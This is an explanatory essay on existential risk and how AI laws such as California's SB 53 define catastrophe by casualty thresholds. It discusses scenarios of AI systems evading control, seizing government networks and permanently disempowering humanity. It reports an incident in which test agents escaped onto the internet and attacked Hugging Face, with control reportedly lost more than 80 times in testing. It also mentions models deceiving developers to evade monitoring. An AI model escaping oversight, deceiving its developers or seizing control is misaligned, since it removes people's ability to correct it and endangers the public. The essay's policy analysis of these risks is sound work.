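# Existential risk and the legal definition of AI catastrophe

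## What existential risk means, and what a legal definition does

An existential risk is a risk of existential catastrophe, meaning an event or process that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. The term comes from philosophy in the early 2000s, and much of the worry about advanced artificial intelligence concerns this kind of risk. Legislators who regulate AI mostly define catastrophe differently, by a casualty threshold, which is a number of deaths or injuries, or an amount of damage, above which the law treats harm as catastrophic. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the most powerful AI models, sets the threshold at about fifty casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Such laws often add a single-incident requirement, which means that all the counted harm must come from one incident.

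An engineered plague that killed everyone would cross any casualty threshold almost at once. So would a large industrial accident, and a regulator could not tell the two apart by the threshold alone. Permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but lose meaningful influence over their future, might never cross it. It seems most likely to stay below the threshold if humans lose that influence step by step, without a single disaster or seizure of power, a process known as gradual disempowerment.

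### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, classified risks by whom they affect and how severely. A risk is personal if it affects one person, local if it affects a local group, and global if it affects all of humankind and its successors. People can recover from an "endurable" harm or find ways to live with it, while a "terminal" harm annihilates them or cripples them permanently. For example, car theft is a personal, endurable risk, and genocide is a local, terminal one. Existential risks are both global and terminal. If one came about, it would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

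In Bostrom's scheme, a world war fought with conventional weapons is not an existential catastrophe, and neither is a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from these horrors. A risk of very large worldwide harm from which humanity might still recover is usually called a global catastrophic risk. An existential catastrophe can be slow. "Whimpers", one of the four categories in Bostrom's 2002 paper, covers a civilization that drifts gradually but irrevocably away from nearly everything of value. A definition that requires a single incident would therefore exclude part of the concept.

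Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, extended the grid through time, so that existential risks became those that would crush all, or almost all, future generations. The reworded definition covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) shortens this to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord explains that losing this potential means humanity can no longer escape a bad set of futures. The world might have no humans, no civilization, or a civilization stuck in a terrible form.

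Writers on AI tend to use similar categories. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list human extinction, irreversible civilizational collapse and permanent human disempowerment as the endpoints. In an irreversible collapse, some people survive but never regain the capacity for a viable civilization. Bostrom points out that anyone who predicts such a collapse has to explain why the survivors would not rebuild. In permanent disempowerment, the cities and the economy may be in good order, but humans have lost their influence over where civilization is heading and have no realistic way of regaining it.

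Lost potential measures the damage and can accompany any of these outcomes. It is the gap between the best future once open to humanity and the best one still open after a catastrophe. It can also arise without these outcomes, as in Bostrom's case of "plateauing", where progress levels off somewhat above today's standard and never resumes, perhaps because a stable world regime blocks new technology. People in that world might live rather well by present standards, but on Bostrom's definition an existential catastrophe would still have happened, and counting victims would not reveal it. In all these cases, the loss is irreversible.

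### Parfit's comparison and its critics

The best-known argument for setting such losses apart from other disasters predates the term "existential risk". In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the second and third was very much greater than the difference between the first and second, though he thought most people would say the opposite.

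A war that killed 99% of the roughly eight billion people alive would leave about 7.9 billion dead. Killing the remaining 1% would add 80 million deaths, about a hundredth as many, but it would also mean that everyone who would have come later is never born. The Earth should stay habitable for perhaps another billion years, and civilization is only thousands of years old. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people are alive at any time for a billion years, there will be at least 10^16 lives of normal length, more than a million times the present population. The worst events of the twentieth century are small by comparison, and the Spanish flu and both world wars barely show on a graph of world population.

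The comparison assumes that the surviving 1% recover. If they never did, the collapse would be irreversible, so the 99% war would also be an existential catastrophe, and most of the moral difference between the two wars would disappear.

Parfit expected support from two groups who agree on little else. Classical utilitarians would point to the enormous amount of happiness that extinction would prevent. People who care less about total happiness than about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world would say that the greatest achievements in these areas still lie ahead.

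Other philosophers reject the ranking. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it prevents people from being born, ends rational life and civilization, makes existing people suffer or die, and causes them psychological trauma. The paper argues from contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if the people it affects could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. People who never exist cannot reject a principle, so only the suffering, deaths and trauma count. On this view, losing the last 1% of people adds 80 million deaths and whatever the final survivors go through, but the loss of the future does not count as a separate wrong.

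Greaves (2023) notes further grounds for doubt in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of competing definitions. Some theories of population ethics give weight only to effects on particular people. Some put relieving suffering far ahead of creating happiness. A few writers hold that humans harm other species so much that an early end to humanity would be an improvement. By contrast, Mogensen records a defence of survival in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that doesn't depend on counting future lives. It holds that humanity is a valuable thing that already exists, and that valuable things are worth conserving.

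Bostrom proposed "maxipok", a rule of thumb that altruists should maximize the chance of an outcome without existential catastrophe. Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi object in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that this makes sense as an exclusive aim only if nearly all likely futures are either extremely good or close to worthless. They think values, institutions and distributions of power could become fixed in the coming century in ways that make the future better or worse by intermediate amounts. If they are right, even a law that covered every existential catastrophe would miss some lasting losses.

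If Finneron-Burns is right, the deaths are most of what is wrong with a violent extinction, so a law that counts deaths is at least counting the right thing, though a threshold of fifty still puts human extinction in the same category as an accident that kills fifty people. If Parfit is right, the count misses nearly all of the loss. Whether disempowerment is an existential catastrophe depends less on this disagreement. Greaves observes that even people who do not think extinction is enormously bad would probably accept some other outcomes, such as a totalitarian takeover made possible by technology, as existential catastrophes.

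### What happened, or what was to be expected

The phrase "permanently destroys most of its potential" is ambiguous when applied to a particular event. Greaves distinguishes between definitions that look at what actually follows from the event (*ex post*) and those that look at what could be expected to follow, given the evidence at the time (*ex ante*).

On the *ex post* version, an event is an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Nobody could be certain at the time that one had occurred. Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world with the help of AI and looks set to last for ever. If there is some chance that it will fall, there is the same chance that the takeover was not an existential catastrophe. The definition can also include harmless acts. Helping a stranger across the road changes which people are later born, through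 a long chain of accidents that might lead to permanent tyranny a century later. Greaves does not think this defeats the definition, but notes that the natural fix is to require a reasonably predictable connection between the event and the loss. Negligence law limits liability to foreseeable harm in much the same way. This requirement would make the definition close to the *ex ante* version.

That version replaces value with expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

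E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)]

Here V is the value of the future, and E(V) is its expected value given the evidence before the event. E_C(V) is the expected value supposing C happens, and E_X(V) is the expected value supposing humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The factor α is "a large fraction", for which Greaves suggests 90%, adding that 50% would also be reasonable. If the expected value of the future is 100 and extinction would reduce it to 0, then with α at 50% an event qualifies when it lowers the expected value below 50.

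A case called Secret Lock-in shows why the word "supposition" needs care. A dictatorship has used AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows, and everyone else still has hope. When the truth comes out, expectations collapse, but the discovery is only evidence of a catastrophe that happened earlier. Greaves therefore prefers to assess what an event would cause and set aside what it would reveal. An alternative is to use objective chances instead of anyone's evidence. These are the kind of chances President Kennedy could estimate when he put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Greaves leans towards using evidence but does not claim to have settled the matter.

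Bostrom and Ord speak of potential, but it is unclear how that differs from expected value. On the simplest reading, potential is the value of the best future that remains possible. Greaves tests this reading with a dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humans die out, but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future is still possible, so hardly any potential has been lost. Yet if life under the regime is about as bad as extinction, the expected value of the future has fallen from 100 to roughly 1. On a second reading, which Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) quotes from Ord, potential is what humanity could expect if it followed the best possible policy. But a locked-in dictatorship is a catastrophe largely because nobody expects humanity to follow that policy. Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, amounts to expected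 value. Lost potential therefore has to concern futures that are realistically open, and judging which futures those are requires probabilities.

### Disempowerment as a catastrophe

Extinction clearly meets all these definitions, but disempowerment takes more argument because everyone may still be alive. Carlsmith addresses it in the last of six premises about the period up to 2070. In the first five, people build AI systems that can plan and that understand how power works, deploy some with faulty objectives, and lose control of them to the point that nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. The sixth premise is that this would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith loosely defines as an event that drastically lowers the value of the paths civilization could realistically follow. If systems with faulty objectives hold power, those objectives largely determine which paths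 remain. Carlsmith gives the sixth premise a probability of 95%, assuming the other five are true.

The remaining doubt is about what the AI systems would do with the world. They might be conscious and flourish themselves, or partly share human values. Perhaps very intelligent minds all arrive at similar, good aims. Carlsmith gives little weight to the idea that they would converge because some aims are intrinsically right, since a program built to lose at chess does not start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent. Other reasons for optimism are harder to judge, and Carlsmith admits to having given this premise little thought. Greaves also allows that replacing *Homo sapiens* with beings of comparable intelligence and sentience need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, though few legislators are likely to take that view.

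Carlsmith's premise also covers only disempowerment that nobody intended. He argues that sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right if people choose it knowingly. A legal definition built on this idea would have to distinguish losing control from deliberately handing it over, but people make many small handovers without thinking of them as a choice about the future.

Very high financial damage seems to be weak evidence that a loss is permanent. The fourth premise of the same argument is that AI systems cause more than a trillion dollars of harm by seeking power, a thousand times the damage threshold in SB 53. Even given that much harm, Carlsmith put the chance that it would grow into the permanent disempowerment of humanity at only 40%. (The estimate for all six premises together was about 5%, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% in 2022.) Covid-19 cost the United States around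 16 trillion dollars, by an estimate that Carlsmith cites, and people there kept control of their future.

### What a legal definition is for

A definition in a statute determines when operative provisions apply. These are the clauses that create duties, powers or penalties, and the definition has no effect without them. For example, a law might define "catastrophic risk", require AI developers to assess such risks before they release a model, let a regulator halt a release that poses one, and fine a company for concealing one. Changing the definition would change the scope of the duty, the power and the penalty together.

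Developers, regulators and courts all have to be able to use the legal definition, at different times and with different information. The developer applies it to its own test results before release. A regulator may have little more than the developer's paperwork. A court may apply it years later, while lawyers on both sides dispute its wording. Greaves can leave α anywhere between 50% and 90%, and regards the vagueness as desirable because the concept is itself vague, but a company facing a fine will want to know the exact value.

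*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) draws requirements for legal definitions from EU and US law. A definition must not be under-inclusive or over-inclusive, and it is over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulating given the regulation's aim. It must also be precise and understandable, and it should be practicable and flexible. The paper applies these requirements to definitions of AI, but they suit definitions of catastrophe equally well. A casualty threshold is precise because people can count deaths and add up financial losses, at least afterwards. "The permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential" is much less precise, since applying it requires a view of what a good future would contain and a forecast with no end date.

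Timing makes this worse, because a penalty for harm usually can't be imposed until the harm has happened. After an extinction there would be no court to impose it, and after a lasting seizure of power the courts may answer to whoever seized it. Even if working courts survived, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a loss will never be reversed. A duty to assess risk, by contrast, applies before any harm occurs and can rest on probabilities. An operative definition of existential catastrophe would therefore have to be applied mostly before the catastrophe.

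Describing the cases of concern directly can make the concept more usable. Greaves explains that a more descriptive definition, which picks out the events its author believes to be the bad ones, can replace a definition in terms of value. "All humans die" is descriptive in this sense, and so is "no human institution can change or shut down the system". Such a definition is narrower, however, and it depends on the author's beliefs about which cases matter, so someone with other beliefs may think it misses the point.

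Whether a definition is too narrow also depends on the law's aim. A threshold of fifty casualties is under-inclusive if the aim is to prevent existential catastrophe, but perhaps suitable if the aim is to prevent serious accidents. Legislatures often state their aims in a purposes clause or in findings, which set out the facts and concerns behind a law. The recitals at the start of an EU regulation have a similar role. Findings and purposes impose no duties or penalties, so a bill can name human extinction in its opening paragraph without requiring anyone to address it.

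Legislative findings can still have some legal effect, because courts consult them when an operative provision is unclear. If a law requires developers to guard against "catastrophic harm" and gives no figure, a finding about extinction or loss of human control could help a judge decide that the phrase covers those outcomes. If the provision specifies fifty casualties in a single incident, the judge has much less to interpret, and the finding will rarely make a difference.

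## California's SB 1047 and SB 53: fifty casualties or a billion dollars

California's legislature has twice passed a bill on catastrophic harm from AI, and State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. That made California the first US state to regulate catastrophic risk from AI, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* noted when the bill passed. New York and Illinois have since adopted nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, and the FRONTIER Act, a 2026 federal bill, reuses it.

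### Extinction in the analysis, "critical harm" in the bill

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), its analysis for a June hearing, with a long quotation from an open letter by current and former employees of AI companies. The letter listed several risks, ending with loss of control of autonomous AI systems "potentially resulting in human extinction". The committee repeated that phrase in its own assessment, calling the amended bill a strong framework for oversight in the face of that danger.

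The bill itself did not mention extinction. Its findings referred to weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and its duties depended on the term "critical harm". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), listed four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for
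- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it
- other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity"

The bill did not define "mass casualties" or require the harm to come from a single incident. The June draft counted damage from cyberattacks "either in a single incident or over multiple related incidents". The final text dropped those words but still covered a "series of cyberattacks". A model that disabled twenty hospitals over six months, with a few deaths at each, could therefore have caused a critical harm.

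The clause on comparable severity set no numerical threshold. Suppose an AI system took permanent control of the state's government without hurting anyone. A prosecutor could have argued that this was a grave harm to public security, at least as severe as $500 million in damage to a power grid. The developer's lawyers would probably have answered that courts tend to read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering things of the same kind, and that everything else on this list was mass casualties or expensive damage. The committee's remark about extinction might have helped the prosecutor a little, since California courts sometimes consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous, but the outcome is hard to predict.

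That uncertainty was also a reason to dislike the clause, because a developer deciding whether to release a model would have had to guess how judges would interpret it. In the comments on *Guide to SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that judges could easily stretch "other grave harms" to suit the politics of the day. Another was confident that judges would follow the text.

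Much of SB 1047 depended on its definition of critical harm. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms and to be able to shut down the models they controlled. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Each year, they would also have had to send the attorney general an assessment of the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms their models might cause. A developer that thought its model could kill everyone would have had to report this, not just that the model might cause mass casualties.

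Under SB 1047, a developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have owed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a new model at the bill's minimum training cost of $100 million, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

### The veto

CSIS, a Washington think tank, quotes parts of Newsom's veto message in *Toward a Federal Framework*, its comparison of frontier AI laws. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also wanted rules better grounded in evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. But he agreed with Wiener on the need to act before a major catastrophe.

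These objections concern which models the law should cover and what evidence should support it, not which harms should count as critical. The veto therefore gave Wiener no particular reason to drop the clause on comparable severity, which SB 53 omits.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report emphasized transparency. Wiener rewrote SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations.

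### From 100 casualties to 50

Under SB 53 as it stood in July 2025, a catastrophic risk had to involve more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to the committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). By the committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the casualty requirement had fallen to more than 50.

The lower number widened the bill, but most of the other changes narrowed it. The committee listed thirteen ways the bill had become narrower to meet its opponents' concerns, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The definition's cyberattack category also became narrower. In July, it covered a model that helped a human with an attack, but by September the model had to carry out the attack with no meaningful human oversight. Hackers who used a model to black out a city would therefore no longer fit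 that category, however many people died.

The July draft had also counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the September text kept only "single incident". If an AI system stole $30 million from each of fifty banks over a year, the $1.5 billion total would probably have counted as one scheme under the July draft. Under the enacted law, the thefts may be fifty separate incidents, each far below the $1 billion threshold. SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, which is a reason to count the thefts together. But a defendant could point out that the legislature removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from the draft.

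| Text | Casualties | Damage | Can related events be added together? | Maximum civil penalty for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (2024, vetoed) | "mass casualties" | at least $500 million | Yes, for a series of cyberattacks; no rule against it elsewhere | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | more than 100 | more than $1 billion | Yes, within one scheme or course of conduct | not yet specified |
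| SB 53, as enacted | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | Only within a "single incident" | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (as amended) and Illinois SB 315 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | Only within a "single incident" | $1 million, then $3 million |

The lower threshold extended the definition to incidents with between 51 and 100 casualties. It did not change the definition's coverage of outcomes that threaten humanity as a whole.

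### SB 53's definition, element by element

The enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things.

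"Foreseeable" rules out harms that no reasonable developer could have anticipated. This is similar to the fix Greaves suggested for definitions of existential catastrophe based only on what actually happens. "Material" is less clear, since the statute doesn't specify whether it refers to the probability of the harm, its size or both.

The risk must come from a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It can arise while the developer is building, storing or using the model, so the definition also covers dangers inside the company before release. A model below the computing threshold poses no "catastrophic risk" under this definition, whatever it can do. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI had identified only three models above the threshold, according to CSIS. SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a wider definition that covers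 general-purpose models of any size.

The model only has to contribute materially to the harm, and does not have to be its main cause. If a terrorist relied on a model for one difficult step in making a pathogen and did the rest unaided, the model would probably have contributed materially to the deaths.

Deaths and serious injuries count equally, so an incident with 51 serious injuries and no deaths meets the threshold. An incident with exactly 50 deaths does not, unless others are seriously injured. Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as damage, even if a panic wipes a trillion dollars off the stock market.

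The statute lists three kinds of conduct. The model may give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It may, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it may evade the control of its developer or user. The statute excludes some risks, including those from information that is already publicly accessible and from lawful federal government activity.

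Most of the duties that depend on this definition concern disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not forbid developers from releasing a dangerous model.

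Only new legislation can change SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who has to comply. Its mandate does not include the definition of "catastrophic risk", and it can only make recommendations to the legislature. SB 1047 was somewhat more flexible, since it required a state agency to update the computing threshold by regulation and adjusted the damage figure for inflation. SB 53 has no inflation adjustment, so its billion-dollar threshold will slowly fall in real terms, while the casualty threshold stays at 50.

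### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the legislature rewrote much of it in 2026 to match California's law. CSIS reports that the changes lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 and added loss of control to the listed risks. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (Dunne, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of the other two states.

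The three laws differ mostly in enforcement. New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations, and Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Auditors check whether a company is complying with the law, which may well make companies take their frameworks more seriously but does not change what counts as a catastrophe. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. If so, an imperfect definition may be tolerable for a while. But all three states now share the same flaws, and each would have to pass a new statute to correct them.

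### Would the definition cover extinction?

A sudden extinction would kill more than 50 people, so the definition formally covers it in most cases. If a model helped someone design a pathogen that killed everyone, the case would involve expert-level assistance with a biological weapon, a single release and about eight billion deaths. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and killed everyone itself, the clause on evading control would apply. The single-incident requirement is unlikely to exclude such cases, because even if the killing took place in several stages, at least one would almost certainly pass 50 deaths.

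SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes some risks no matter how many people they might kill. Suppose the armed forces lawfully use a frontier model to interpret warning data, and there is a foreseeable risk that its mistakes will start a nuclear war. This would not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because the law excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. There may be good constitutional reasons for a state to leave the armed forces alone. The definition also excludes risks from any model below the computing threshold, even one that could end humanity.

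### Would it cover a bloodless takeover?

Permanent disempowerment is a harder case, even when it is sudden. In one hypothetical case, an AI system evades its developer's control, takes over the computer networks a government depends on, and makes itself impossible to remove. Nobody dies, officials keep their jobs and carry out the system's instructions, and people go to work as before.

The takeover clearly involves the listed conduct, because the system has evaded control and has probably also committed a cyberattack. The required harm may be missing. Without 51 deaths or serious injuries, the takeover meets the definition only if it damages or destroys more than $1 billion in property, or deprives its owners of it. It might well do so if the system emptied bank accounts or wrecked data centres. If the system left everyone's belongings where they were, a lawyer would have to argue that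 people "lose" property when they still hold the title but can no longer decide what happens to it. That argument might succeed for the data centres that the system occupies, but it would be much harder to make for a parliament's power to legislate, which nobody owns.

Whether a takeover met the definition would therefore depend on the incidental damage it caused, so an efficient takeover would be less likely to qualify than a clumsy one. A takeover that caused $1.1 billion in damage would count, and one that caused $900 million would not, although people would have lost the same influence over their future in both.

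A takeover by people who use AI fits the definition even less well. If a small group directed an obedient model to seize power for them, the model would not have evaded its user's control, and the clause on cyberattacks and crimes would not apply because humans would be closely supervising the model. Unless the group used the model to make a weapon of mass destruction, none of the three listed forms of conduct would be present. The plotters might also be federal officials, who could argue that their activity was lawful. A slow loss of influence would be even harder to fit into a single incident than these sudden changes.

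### The attack on Hugging Face

The law had an early test in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental models that OpenAI was testing got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

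The state concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines that risk by the same 50 casualties or billion dollars. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can qualify without hurting anyone, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

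Earlier drafts were more likely to cover such a case. In July 2025 SB 53 still covered a loss of control that caused only property damage. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted autonomously, other than at a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. Wiener told Pho's readers, in effect, that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

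On November 15, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, announcing the case in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI may contest how serious these cases were. But if the worry is a permanent loss of control, repeated temporary losses are about the most relevant evidence a regulator could get. SB 53 requires developers to report them mainly when someone gets hurt.

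### Sixty deaths and eight billion

The threshold also makes no distinction among the harms above it. Suppose a developer finds two risks while testing a model. One is a 10% chance of an accident that kills 60 people. The other is a 0.1% chance of a pandemic that kills all eight billion people alive. Multiplying each probability by the number of deaths gives the expected deaths:

0.10 × 60 = 6

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000

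By this measure the pandemic is more than a million times worse, even without counting the loss of all future generations, which Parfit thought mattered most. The expected deaths would be equal only if the chance of extinction fell to about one in 1.3 billion. Yet if both risks are foreseeable and material, SB 53 classes both as catastrophic risks and imposes the same duties for each. The definition gives no reason to prioritize the pandemic, even for a developer with enough staff to address only one of the risks.

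The threshold can also put risks in the wrong order. An event certain to kill exactly 50 people and seriously injure no one else does not count as a catastrophic risk, although its expected deaths are about eight times those of the accident.

The word "material" could make this problem worse. If it refers only to probability, a court might accept a 10% chance of the accident as material but reject a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction. A court could instead weigh probability and size together, as the US Supreme Court did for securities law in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), which held that the materiality of a possible merger depends on both how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company. On that reading, a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction is plainly material.

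This seems the better interpretation of SB 53. The legislature found that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", which supports this reading, but findings impose no duties. Even on this reading, a risk's size only helps determine whether it qualifies as catastrophic. Once it qualifies, its size doesn't affect what the developer must do.

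The penalties also leave little room to account for the scale of a risk. A large developer that fails to publish or report what the law requires, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework owes at most $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue, since the law defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue a year. The amount depends on the violation's severity, so a court could impose a larger penalty for concealing a risk of extinction than for concealing a risk of 51 injuries, but the maximum is the same for both. California can still use its other laws, as it has done against OpenAI.

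### The threshold as a floor

Supporters of SB 53 can reply to this criticism that the casualty threshold is a minimum that determines when a developer must begin to assess, disclose and report, and that nobody meant it to rank one disaster against another. Fire regulations might apply to every building with more than 50 occupants without implying that a fire in a small theatre is as bad as one that destroys a city.

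The law's design supports this reply. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policies. The law relies on companies to design their own risk management and gives government bodies the means to check their claims. It also lets developers use "multiple-tiered thresholds" in their frameworks, so a company can set stricter safeguards for risks to all of humanity than for risks to sixty people.

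Once a company has made such a commitment, the law can hold the company to it. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI may have violated SB 53 by releasing models without publishing promised risk assessments, including assessments of loss of control (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, a company's own framework can make the law stricter in practice than the statutory definition suggests. A company could object that the statute defines a framework as a plan for managing catastrophic risks, so anything in the document about smaller or different harms is voluntary. It could also revise the framework if it published the new version with a justification within 30 days.

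A low threshold has another advantage for people who worry about extinction. Developers could easily avoid a law that applied only to risks of killing everyone by denying that their models were anywhere near that dangerous. It is much harder to deny that a model able to help with biological weapons might contribute to 51 deaths. The tests that reveal the smaller danger would often reveal the larger one too.

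The reply is fairly persuasive for sudden extinction, but not for a bloodless takeover, which may never reach the threshold. It also doesn't explain why developers should be free to stop their analysis at the threshold. A company can comply with SB 53 by reporting that a model might contribute to more than 50 deaths, without estimating whether the likely toll is 60 people or eight billion. SB 1047 would have required that estimate in the annual statement on the nature and magnitude of critical harms. California could add the same requirement to SB 53 and leave the threshold at 50 deaths.

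## Two American texts that name existential risk

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention human extinction, but at least two federal texts refer to existential risk by name. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law in December 2022 as part of that year's defence authorization act. It requires federal agencies to study dangers to civilization from many sources, including new technologies. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), a Senate bill from September 2025, would create a federal testing programme for the most powerful AI systems.

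### Extinction in federal law

The U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Neither definition has a casualty threshold.

The Act defines existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom does, limiting it to extinction. If civilization collapsed permanently but some people survived, or if everyone survived under the permanent control of an AI system, the Act would not class the outcome as existential. Both could still count as global catastrophes, since each is plausibly a setback to civilization. But that category also includes setbacks from which humanity would recover in twenty years, so the Act does not distinguish permanent losses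 short of extinction from temporary ones.

A third term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", is much looser. It covers threats that may cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure" or significant harm to civilization. Read literally, it includes a cyberattack that could bring down one country's power grid. The original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, covered only threats that could harm or destroy civilization on a global scale or lead to human extinction. Congress removed the reference to extinction and added the one to infrastructure.

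The Act's definitions do not mention AI. Their examples of threats include pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes, and intentional or accidental threats from "emerging technologies". But the senators behind the bill had AI in mind. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report on the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), lists the abuse of AI as a possible emerging risk. The committee's press release, *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, warned of "AI systems gone awry".

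### What the agencies have to do

The Act assigns its duties mainly to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). They had a year to send Congress an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk, and must send a new one every ten years. The U.S. Code requires each assessment to include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. Each assessment must also list possible threats (even very unlikely ones), forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years, and recommend legislation where appropriate.

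The agencies must also add an annex to each of the federal government's joint disaster plans, with a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe. The planners must assume that much of the country's infrastructure has failed, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces cannot help much. FEMA must then test the strategy in a national exercise, and the Secretary must report to Congress on how it went.

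Plans of this kind are useful after a disaster that leaves survivors and a federal government that still serves them, so they would be of little use after human extinction or an AI takeover.

The Act, the only one of the two texts that is law, does little to prevent such outcomes directly. It gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports. It places no duties on AI companies, even one whose model might kill everyone, and the Senate committee found that the bill would impose no mandates on the private sector.

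### RAND's assessment

The agencies commissioned the first assessment from a research centre that RAND, a policy research organization, runs for the Department of Homeland Security. It appeared around the end of October 2024, ten months after the deadline, according to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024). *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews the unclassified literature on AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

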